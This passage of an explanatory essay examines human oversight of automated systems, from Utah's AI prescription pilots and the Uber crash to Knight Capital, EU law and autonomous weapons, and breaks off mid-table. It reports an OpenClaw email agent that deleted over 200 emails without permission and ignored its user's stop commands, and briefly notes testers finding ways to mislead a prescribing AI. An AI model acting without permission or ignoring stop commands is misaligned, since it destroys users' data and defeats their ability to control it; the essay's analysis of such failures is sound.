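It's also unclear how often an AI should match physicians' decisions before they review less of its work. Doctronic's agreement lists the match rate as a benchmark but gives no figure. Legion Health, another company renewing prescriptions under Utah's programme, must exceed 98% before physicians stop checking renewals in advance and 99% before they move to random checks, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. Even at 97%, Doctronic's early results would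 not have met the first threshold.

After about three months, the office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit to mislead the system. Seven months after the launch, physicians were still checking every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the pilot had produced no evidence about what happens when they stop.

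In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. They warned that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years if nobody reassessed them. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). This answers the concern about phase 1, but the board's main worry applies to the later phases.

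Utah has gone further with acne by letting AI write first prescriptions. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes a Nolla Health pilot covering eight creams and gels. Physicians check the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, the next 400 patients' weekly, and at least 10% of prescriptions each month after that. The possible side effects are mostly redness, dryness and peeling, so a mistake is likely to be visible and reversible, unlike some mistakes with heart drugs.

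### Patients the evidence leaves out

MASAI's results come from one country's screening programme, and AI-supported reading may work differently elsewhere. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000, against 5.7 without it. In a Korean programme where one radiologist reads each scan, detection was 13.8% higher with AI support. Neither study was randomised, and higher detection doesn't show that using fewer readers would be safe in either country.

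The software might also work less well for some groups. Epocrates reports that in MASAI, sensitivity improved consistently across age groups and levels of breast density. These comparisons can't show whether the improvement held across ethnic groups. Even a large trial has little power to detect such differences. In MASAI, a group that made up a tenth of the women would have had only eight or nine interval cancers in each arm of the trial. Screening programmes could keep counting interval cancers by group after they adopt the software, which would give them many more cases to compare.

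Utah's office doesn't know how patients who choose an AI prescription renewal differ from those who don't. The system may also lack their medical records. Surescripts data show what pharmacies dispensed, but not whether a patient's kidneys have deteriorated since. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) concedes that such information matters most for long-term illness, which the pilot targets.

The memorandum nevertheless recommends against requiring access to records. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a requirement could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. Doctors and pharmacists also renew many prescriptions without full records, and patients who run out of medicine can also be harmed. The office instead wants Doctronic to encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and to document why any decline.

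It argues in part that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory tests. But the same memorandum proposes a recent blood test for chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug on the list, and up-to-date laboratory results for three drugs that prevent blood clots. The list was therefore less protective than the memorandum assumed when it argued for optional records. A newer renewal pilot by the company August AI will have outside evaluators and better access to records, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), but no results have been reported yet.

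### Who is responsible for a bad renewal?

Doctronic stated in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for AI renewals. It now bars companies in its medical pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires them to have either malpractice insurance that covers AI or enough money to self-insure.

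Each prescription also carries a licensed physician's name. This is a weak safeguard once review is relaxed, because the physician may not have seen the renewal before the patient takes the drug. The original agreement protects physicians from professional discipline if they serve only as the named prescriber. Sterz and colleagues would not hold such a physician morally responsible, since the physician had neither the information nor the opportunity to prevent the error. Insurance is more useful to an injured patient if she can prove the renewal caused her injury.

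### Harm that appears years later

The two-year wait for interval cancers also means developers may update the software before the results are in. MASAI tested version 1.7, while the Norwegian researchers were already comparing it with version 2.1.

A screening programme can test each new version of its AI before using it, by running it on old mammograms from women whose later diagnoses are known. In the Norwegian comparison, the new version gave the top score to more of the cancers that radiologists had found, but to no more of the interval cancers (44.5%, against 45.0% with the old version). An update can therefore do better on the cancers radiologists already catch without improving on the ones they miss. Such tests can't show how radiologists will respond to the new scores, though. Physicians in the heart-sound experiment rarely noticed that their AI was failing, so a programme shouldn't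 count on its remaining readers to detect a bad update.

For prescriptions, the main safeguard against harm that appears late is a regular appointment with a clinician. The office proposed that patients on the three anti-clotting drugs see a physician after about 90 days and have a review twice a year after that. Patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid that can weaken bones, would see a physician after 60 days and then every three months. These visits could reveal damage that an online questionnaire would miss, but the pilot has not yet shown that they do.

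The published plan also has no comparison group. If some patients deteriorate after a year of AI renewals, the office won't know whether they would have deteriorated anyway. It could find out by offering AI renewals to a random half of eligible volunteers while the rest renew as usual, then comparing hospital admissions and missed doses in the two groups over several years.

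## What happens when a person has only seconds to intervene?

A breast-screening programme can wait two years to learn which cancers its radiologists missed. Someone supervising a car or a trading system may have only seconds to correct it. In that time she must notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act. The machine must then respond, as a car does when it brakes. She can prevent the harm only if

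notice + understand + decide + act + machine's response < time until the harm is irreversible

A person has a single deadline for preventing a collision, but other kinds of harm accumulate until someone stops them. The damage is then roughly the rate of harm multiplied by the time the person takes to intervene. If an agent wrongly deletes two files a second and its user needs a minute to stop it, the user loses 120 files.

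### Watching the road or waiting for a request

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and step in without being asked. At Level 3, the driver may read or watch a film but must take over when the car requests it. At Level 4, the car handles all the driving within a defined area and set of conditions, so nobody aboard needs to be ready to drive. A Level 3 car therefore watches for problems in the driver's place, which helps only if it detects its own problems early enough for the driver to take over.

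Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies of how long drivers take to start braking or steering after a request or a hazard. The average was 2.72 seconds, but it varied with the situation:

| Situation | Average takeover time |
|---|---:|
| Level 2 | 2.14 seconds |
| Level 3 or above | 2.80 seconds |
| No handheld device | 2.54 seconds |
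| Handheld device | 3.61 seconds |
| High urgency | 2.25 seconds |
| Low urgency | 3.95 seconds |

Drivers in an experiment also took over about one second faster the second time than the first. On the road, months might pass between takeovers, so many real takeovers may be more like the first.

These figures don't show how fast people can react. The longest average, almost 20 seconds, came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which nobody needed to hurry. And nearly all the studies used simulators. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) calculated an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. But those drivers were probably trained testers who were already watching the road.

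Some drivers also need much longer than the average. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues describe, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a typical skewed curve, about 1 in 12 would need more than 7 seconds and 1 in 80 more than 10. The situation wasn't urgent, so they might be faster in an emergency, but a car that gave drivers only the average time would leave many of them too little.

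Giving every driver much more time only partly solves the problem, because a driver who sees no reason for an early request to take over may treat it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car predict how long each driver will need and add a buffer.

Takeover time ends when the driver begins to act, but the car still has to slow down. At 45 miles per hour, a car travels about 180 feet in 2.72 seconds and needs roughly another 75 feet to stop under hard braking.

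### The 2018 Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber intended the car to drive itself eventually, but during testing an operator in the driver's seat had to watch the road and prevent collisions. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

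| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---:|---|
| 6 | The operator looked down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | The car detected the pedestrian but classified her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car left a curve, and an attentive driver could now be expected to see her |
| 1.2 | The car recognised an emergency but held back its brakes for a second, without an alert |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
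| 0.2 | The car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

The operator started steering about a second after she looked up, which is quick by the standards of the takeover studies. Most of her delay came from not noticing the hazard. She had streamed a television show throughout the trip and was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads.

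The car detected the pedestrian early but failed to recognize that she was crossing the road. Its software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement each time. It also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The company relied on the operator during that second, but the car did not warn her when it began.

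The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start responding, and concluded that this would probably have been enough. The average Level 2 takeover time of 2.14 seconds is near the low end of that range, so the margin may have been small. But the car didn't need to stop completely. Volvo, which built the car, simulated its standard emergency braking starting 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of 20 simulations the car slowed enough for the pedestrian to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour.

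The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British closed-course test also found that the Volvo system would avoid the collision or greatly reduce the car's speed. Uber had switched that system off during automated driving because the two radars might interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise conflicting commands.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one. Supervisors rarely checked the cameras facing the operators, although Uber had already found 18 operators breaking its phone policy.

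Uber later restored the second operator, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. It also installed a camera system that chimes when operators look away for several seconds, which helps them notice the lapse before a hazard appears.

### Waymo's cars have no driver to rescue them

Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. The company explained in 2024 that a car can send remote staff a request for help with a confusing scene, such as a blocked lane. Staff can answer questions or propose a path, but the car's software evaluates their input and stays in control of the driving. Remote help works only when the car can wait for an answer, and Waymo's design doesn't depend on a person reacting to a pedestrian two seconds ahead.

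Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The Waymo figures include crashes that were another driver's fault. They come from reports that US regulators require, while the human figures come mainly from police records in the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways and adjusts the human rates for where its cars drive, because some streets are more dangerous than others. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that last adjustment, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes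 than human drivers.

The serious-injury figure is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with an expected 58. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since the plausible range for the reduction is about 85% to 99%.

Waymo did this analysis itself, although it publishes the data and has described the method in peer-reviewed papers. The comparison can't fully adjust for the time of day. The human group also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so the advantage over a sober, attentive driver in a new car could be smaller. The results cover the whole service, including any help from remote staff. They are strong evidence that Waymo's cars can operate safely in these cities without a human ready to take the wheel, but they don't suggest that Uber could safely have removed the operator from its much less capable car in 2018.

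### Why airliners keep a second pilot

Some in the aviation industry want to let one pilot fly a large airliner during the cruise while the other rests, and perhaps later to have only one pilot for the entire flight. In 2025, drawing on research into both ideas, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that cruising with one pilot at the controls is as safe as cruising with two. Its main concerns were fatigue, sleep inertia (grogginess after waking), physiological needs, the loss of cross-checks, and how to detect that a pilot is incapacitated.

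Sleep inertia, the grogginess people feel after waking, may prevent a second person on board from helping in time. A resting pilot has to wake up, return to the controls and work out what has happened before she can help. In the driving studies, just having their eyes closed beforehand delayed drivers' takeover by about 1.2 seconds, though few experiments tested this.

A second pilot who is awake can take over if the first collapses, and can question a mistake before it causes harm. Her presence may also influence how the first pilot works. Similarly, a driver would find it harder to watch television for 40 minutes with a colleague in the next seat. The NTSB thought that Uber's second operator, whose main job was to record events on a laptop, had served partly as a reminder to the driver of her responsibilities.

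The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, argues that automation can support two pilots but can't make up for the absence of one, though pilots have jobs at stake. EASA leaves open the possibility that future cockpits could monitor a pilot's alertness and reduce her workload enough for single-pilot flying, but it wants airlines to gain experience with such technology while two pilots are still flying. Uber, by contrast, removed its second operator before it had an effective way to monitor the first.

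### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

On 1 August 2012, a software fault at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, caused losses of more than $460 million. Knight had left an obsolete function in the program that sent its orders to the market. When staff installed new code incorrectly, certain orders triggered the old function, and the program could no longer detect when it had filled them. The SEC, the US markets regulator, found that the program sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

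The eventual loss was about $10 million for each minute the fault continued. Knight could have noticed the problem before the market opened, when its systems sent automated email alerts, but Investment Executive reports that the firm didn't act on them. Once trading began, staff tried to find the fault while orders kept flowing. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from servers where it was working correctly, which made matters worse by activating the old function there too. The firm also lacked adequate written procedures for responding to such an incident, according to Finance Magnates.

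Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that the firm hadn't connected its risk-monitoring tool to anything that would stop orders automatically once Knight's exposure passed a set limit. The SEC put the unwanted positions at about $3.5 billion in shares bought and $3.15 billion in shares sold short. If the positions had built up evenly, a $100 million limit on the total would have stopped the program after about 40 seconds. If losses had grown in proportion, Knight would have lost about $7 million.

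US rules already required automatic limits. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that firms with direct market access must have controls on erroneous and duplicate orders, and on orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

A kill switch halts all of a system's activity at once. In trading, it typically blocks new orders and cancels those still waiting. Its main advantage is that a person can use it without first understanding the fault. She still has to notice the problem and decide to stop legitimate business as well, and she may hesitate while colleagues believe they are close to a repair. An automatic limit takes effect without waiting for her decision, but if it is set too low, it will interrupt normal trading. Neither the switch nor the limit reverses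 trades the firm has already made.

### An email agent that ignored "stop"

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, reported that an AI agent had deleted emails from her main inbox without permission. She was using OpenClaw, an agent that can run on a person's own computer and manage their accounts. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 messages, according to TechBriefly (2026).

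Yue used her phone to send the agent commands to stop, but it carried on. To stop it, she had to run to the Mac mini it was using. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* notes that she published screenshots of the commands the agent had ignored. The news reports rely on her account, and nobody appears to have published an independent analysis of the agent's logs.

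The agent had worked well for weeks on a smaller test inbox. Yue believes that the larger inbox triggered compaction, a process that replaces the earlier part of a long session with a summary, and that the instruction to wait got lost. If she is right, the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction and so couldn't have revealed the problem. A test of an agent's obedience should therefore run at least as long as the real task and include attempts to stop the agent partway through.

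Unlike the Uber operator, Yue noticed the problem and quickly decided what to do, but she had difficulty carrying it out. A stop command sent as a chat message only works if the agent reads and obeys it, so it can fail along with the agent. A control that ends the program or revokes its access to the email account doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. It also has to be within reach, which for someone away from her desk means on her phone.

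### Designing for the time available

One option is to slow the machine down. When Uber resumed testing, it cut the maximum speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour. For a driver who takes 2.72 seconds to react, that roughly halves the stopping distance, from about 250 feet to 120. An email agent could delete one message every ten seconds, so a user who needed a minute to stop it would lose six messages. But clearing 10,000 messages would take 28 hours. It makes more sense to slow only the destructive actions and let the agent read and sort at full speed, though someone still has to be watching.

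Making actions reversible gives people more time without slowing the work. If the agent can only move messages to a bin that it can't empty, the user may have weeks to recover them instead of seconds to save them. This is often the best choice for software agents, because data is easy to copy. It is less useful in trading, where a firm usually can't cancel a completed trade just because its own software made a mistake, and it doesn't help in a collision.

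When harm is both fast and irreversible, an automatic stop is usually better than a person. It needs a measurable sign of trouble, such as Knight's exposure or the number of emails deleted in a minute, and a safe way to stop. Pausing an email agent rarely hurts anyone, but braking hard on a busy road can cause a crash. Uber's worry about false alarms was therefore reasonable, even though its solution was dangerous. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its automation has to keep flying until someone can take over or the aircraft can land.

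If none of these gives a person enough time, the company should stop relying on a person to intervene and show that the machine is safe without one. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a company's cars would need to drive about 14 million miles without one before it could be reasonably confident that they do better. Until it has that evidence, it needs operators who can intervene in time, so it has to monitor their attention and keep automatic braking on in case they fail.

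## Does requiring a human decision protect people's rights and lives?

A good enough crash record can justify letting a car drive with nobody ready to take the wheel, but an equally good record might not justify letting software refuse loans, set prison sentences or pick military targets by itself. People want a human to make these decisions for reasons besides accuracy.

Suppose a bank's software turns down Maria's loan application. An officer who reviews the refusal might catch a mistake. Maria and the bank can also hold the officer responsible if the refusal was wrong. And Maria may feel that the bank owes her the respect of having a person decide, someone who can hear why last year was unusual and explain the decision to her.

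If the software gets 50 of 1,000 applications wrong, and officers who review its decisions get 60 wrong, then on accuracy alone the bank should drop the review. But those figures don't show whether anyone took responsibility for Maria's refusal or listened to her. Someone who values those things could reasonably accept ten more errors to get them, as long as the officers do take responsibility and listen. Whether they do can also be tested, but not by measuring a catch rate.

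### What European law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a ban that applies even if nobody complains. The ban doesn't cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

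The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since a bank could have an officer click "confirm" on every refusal. The Court narrowed it in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. Without this ruling, an applicant could have struggled to find out how the score worked, because the lender didn't know and the agency could say it hadn't made the decision.

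The Court didn't say how much reliance is too much. As with permission prompts, a high rate of agreement wouldn't show whether an officer was judging for herself.

Article 14 of the AI Act regulates how companies design high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. It doesn't require a person to approve every decision. The system must, as far as is appropriate, enable its overseers to:

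- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system or stop it safely.

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

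These duties don't apply yet. An amendment to the Act, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018.

### Bankers and recruiters with a biased adviser

Both laws assume that a person can stop a system from treating people unfairly. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to pay back. Then 1,411 professionals from the two countries each saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair. Recruiters earned more if their choice had done more sums, and bankers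 earned more if theirs had repaid more.

One group of professionals chose without help. A second group had advice from an AI that considered gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. A third had advice from a "fair" AI that considered neither. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and warned the second group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Discriminatory AI |
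|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Repaid to bankers, per 100 lent | 109 | 107 | 110 |
| Repaid if bankers had followed the AI | – | 115 | 120 |
| Sums done by recruiters' choices | 59 | 60 | 60 |
| Sums if recruiters had followed the AI | – | 61 | 65 |

Participants' choices were about as good as random picks, with or without an AI. Even when the AI rated one person far above the other, they followed it only about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had ignored it. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and rated the two as equally fair.

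The discriminatory AI still led participants to choose fewer Italians and more men, though the researchers' accounts differ on whether it created an overall bias against women or only reduced an existing bias in favour of women. With the fair AI, the gender bias disappeared, but German participants still favoured Germans. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by the same researchers, attributes this to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice even when it is good. Participants overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences.

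The table suggests that a banker might also go along with a discriminatory system because following it would have earned more than following the fair one. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the AI had learned from the same people it was rating. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, most put their employer's interests ahead of challenging its norms. When fairness costs the employer money, it is hard to meet Sterz and colleagues' condition that an overseer must want to do the job properly.

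The experiment is strong evidence against assuming that a professional will correct a biased recommendation, even after a warning. But participants saw only six characteristics of each applicant and couldn't speak to them, so the experiment didn't test whether a reviewer would do better after hearing from the applicant.

### Teachers correcting a grade

The Joint Research Centre's participants couldn't know which person in a pair had done better, but the teachers in Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, could work out the right grade from what they were shown. The researchers sent 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a list marking each of its five answers as correct or incorrect. Every exercise already had an incorrect grade of 5 out of 10. Some exercises had four correct answers and deserved an 8, while others had one and deserved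 a 2. The researchers randomly told teachers that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI, then asked what grade the work should get.

The table shows how far teachers' own grades were from the correct grade. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be off by 3 points.

| | Grade from "a colleague" | Grade from "an AI" | Adjusted difference (plausible range) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Too harsh (deserved 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
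| Too lenient (deserved 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers were worse at correcting an unfairly low grade when they thought an AI had given it. Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 22% after adjusting for teachers' characteristics and where they worked, and about 14% without adjustment. When a grade was too high, thinking an AI had given it made no clear difference.

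The AI label accounts for only a small part of the teachers' failure to fully correct the harsh grade. Even when they thought a colleague had given it, their own grades were off by 1.38 points on average, nearly half the original error. Some teachers may have had their own views about how to mark the exercise, but most of the uncorrected error would presumably remain if a human did the first round of grading.

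Goulas and colleagues link the effect of the label mainly to teachers' views of the grader's competence. They asked for these views after the teachers had graded, so the teachers could have been justifying what they had already done.

Teachers could also comment on AI grading. About three-quarters of the comments expressing reservations were about moral or ethical blind spots, such as whether an AI would consider a student's illness or difficult home life. Making the AI more accurate wouldn't resolve those objections, because these teachers thought a grade should sometimes reflect more than the number of correct answers.

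### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that such failures make human oversight rules harmful as well as ineffective. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

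His first objection is that people can't do what these policies require. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining an algorithm's output to people and teaching them about its flaws haven't reliably fixed these problems.

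Green's second objection is that a human reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, when sentencing. The court knew of concerns about the program's accuracy and bias, but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score if it can't affect the sentence, and that if it can, the concerns about its accuracy and bias still need an answer.

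He proposes that a government agency should have to justify an algorithm before adopting it. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police. For others, the agency would have to show that the algorithm is trustworthy and that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on individual judgement. If the agency plans to have people oversee the algorithm, it would need evidence that they can, from experiments first with members of the public and then with the officials who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve new surveillance technology.

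One reply is that reviewers sometimes succeed. Green himself cites a study of child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their screening tool's errors. Simple measures may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments in which people warned that an AI could be wrong adopted less of its bias. But the bankers and recruiters were also warned, and the warning doesn't seem to have protected them.

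Another reply is that flawed oversight may still be better than none. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* agrees that the AI Act rests on doubtful assumptions about human judgement, but calls oversight a necessary safeguard. Green doesn't want agencies to simply remove the reviewer either. The disagreement is mostly about whether an agency may use a system before showing that the reviewer helps.

The guide *Human oversight* notes that the adopted AI Act is more specific about overseers' abilities and training than the 2021 proposal Green examined. Before public bodies use most high-risk systems, the Act also requires them to assess how the systems could affect people's fundamental rights and to describe their oversight arrangements. It still doesn't require public approval or evidence that those arrangements work.

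Green's proposal would have drawbacks. Experiments and public votes take time, and delay does harm if the existing human decisions are worse than the algorithm's. Elected bodies can also approve unjust systems when the people affected are unpopular. But his demand for evidence is hard to dispute when reviewers are there to improve accuracy, because an agency that can't show they reduce errors has no basis for relying on them to do so.

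### A right to be heard

Someone could accept all of Green's evidence about accuracy and still think that Maria deserves a human decision. *Better together*, an article on oversight under the AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, alongside equal treatment. Scholars disagree about when people are owed a human decision. Green cites Aziz Huq, who argues against a general right to one, and Reuben Binns, who argues that justice for individuals needs human judgement when a decision depends on ethics and context.

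A quick check of every case is probably a poor way to provide this. Suppose the bank has 50 hours of officers' time for 1,000 applications. The officers could spend three minutes on each one, mostly without contacting the applicant. Or the software could decide first, and the officers could spend an hour with each of 50 people who appeal. Maria would get much more attention under the second arrangement, but it would help her only if the officer could change the result.

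Appeals would also suit the grading errors. When an AI had given the grade, teachers most often failed to correct marks that were unfairly low, and students with those marks have a reason to complain. Green objects that a right to human review puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or money to use that right. A bank could reduce the burden by having an officer call everyone it refuses. It could then measure how many people speak to an officer, how many get reasons they understand and how often the decision changes.

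### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the system and those who built it.

Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after facial recognition wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed the police investigation, and so did the police chief, who said that detectives had been sloppy and that the technology hadn't failed. Yet the chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives deserve some blame for not checking the match more carefully, but they hadn't chosen to buy such an unreliable system.

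The 2018 Uber crash is a less clear example because the operator had far more control than Elish's term suggests. She could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber, even though the company had removed the second operator and switched off the car's standard emergency braking.

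Requiring a human decision can make it harder to hold the right people responsible, because the officer who clicks "confirm" is easier to identify than the manager who gave her three minutes per case. A better rule would also name the people who chose the system, set the reviewers' workload and decided what information the reviewers would see.

### Human judgement and the use of force

Once activated, autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person who activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Many military drones are not autonomous weapons, because a remote operator chooses the target.

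The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise this judgment by deciding where to use a weapon, for how long and against what kinds of target, so a person doesn't have to approve each attack. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against fast attacks. The meaning of "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation, so the rule can work for very different systems but is hard for an outsider to enforce.

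Accidents involving Patriot, a US air-defence system, had already shown how little protection a human decision can add. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile homing in on its radar. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to trust the system. Some of their communications equipment hadn't arrived, so they lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot.

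A person had authorised the attack on the Tornado but had almost no independent way to tell that the classification was wrong. The US Defense Science Board, which reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005, noted that coalition aircraft had made about 41,000 flights in an area with up to 60 Patriot units. With that many flights, even a very unlikely failure could kill someone. The board recommended giving operators more control, but also better ways to identify friendly aircraft and a better view of the airspace. A second officer looking at the same wrong label would probably not have helped much.

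In war, too, better accuracy would address only one of the reasons to require a human decision. A machine that mistook fewer friendly aircraft for missiles than crews do would save lives, but it couldn't stand trial for an unlawful attack, and some people believe that only a human being should decide to kill another. The law of war already requires people who use autonomous weapons to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The International Committee of the Red Cross doubts that people can do this with weapons whose effects they can't predict. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest.

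Governments disagree even about how to commit themselves to human control of nuclear weapons. In 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution demanding such control over nuclear command systems (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). Russia voted against it, and so did the US, Britain and France, although those three had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

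Talks on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate binding rules. Countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) adds that a group of government experts will draft the text and may recommend making it binding. In October, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate an instrument. But the talks take place under a weapons convention that works by consensus, so any of its 128 member countries can still block a binding agreement.

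## Should an agent defer to a person who judges less well than it does?

The belief that only a human should decide to kill doesn't depend on whether people or machines are more accurate. But most of an agent's decisions are more ordinary, and its user mainly wants a good result, so it matters whether the agent judges better than the person who can overrule it. An agent that always defers to a person, letting their decision override its own judgement, will repeat that person's mistakes.

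### When the AI is the better judge

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the combined systems. The pair outperformed the person by about half a standard deviation when the person was better alone, but did worse than the AI by about the same amount when the AI was better alone.

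One set of experiments shows both patterns. The display, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy were the same for both tasks:

| | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
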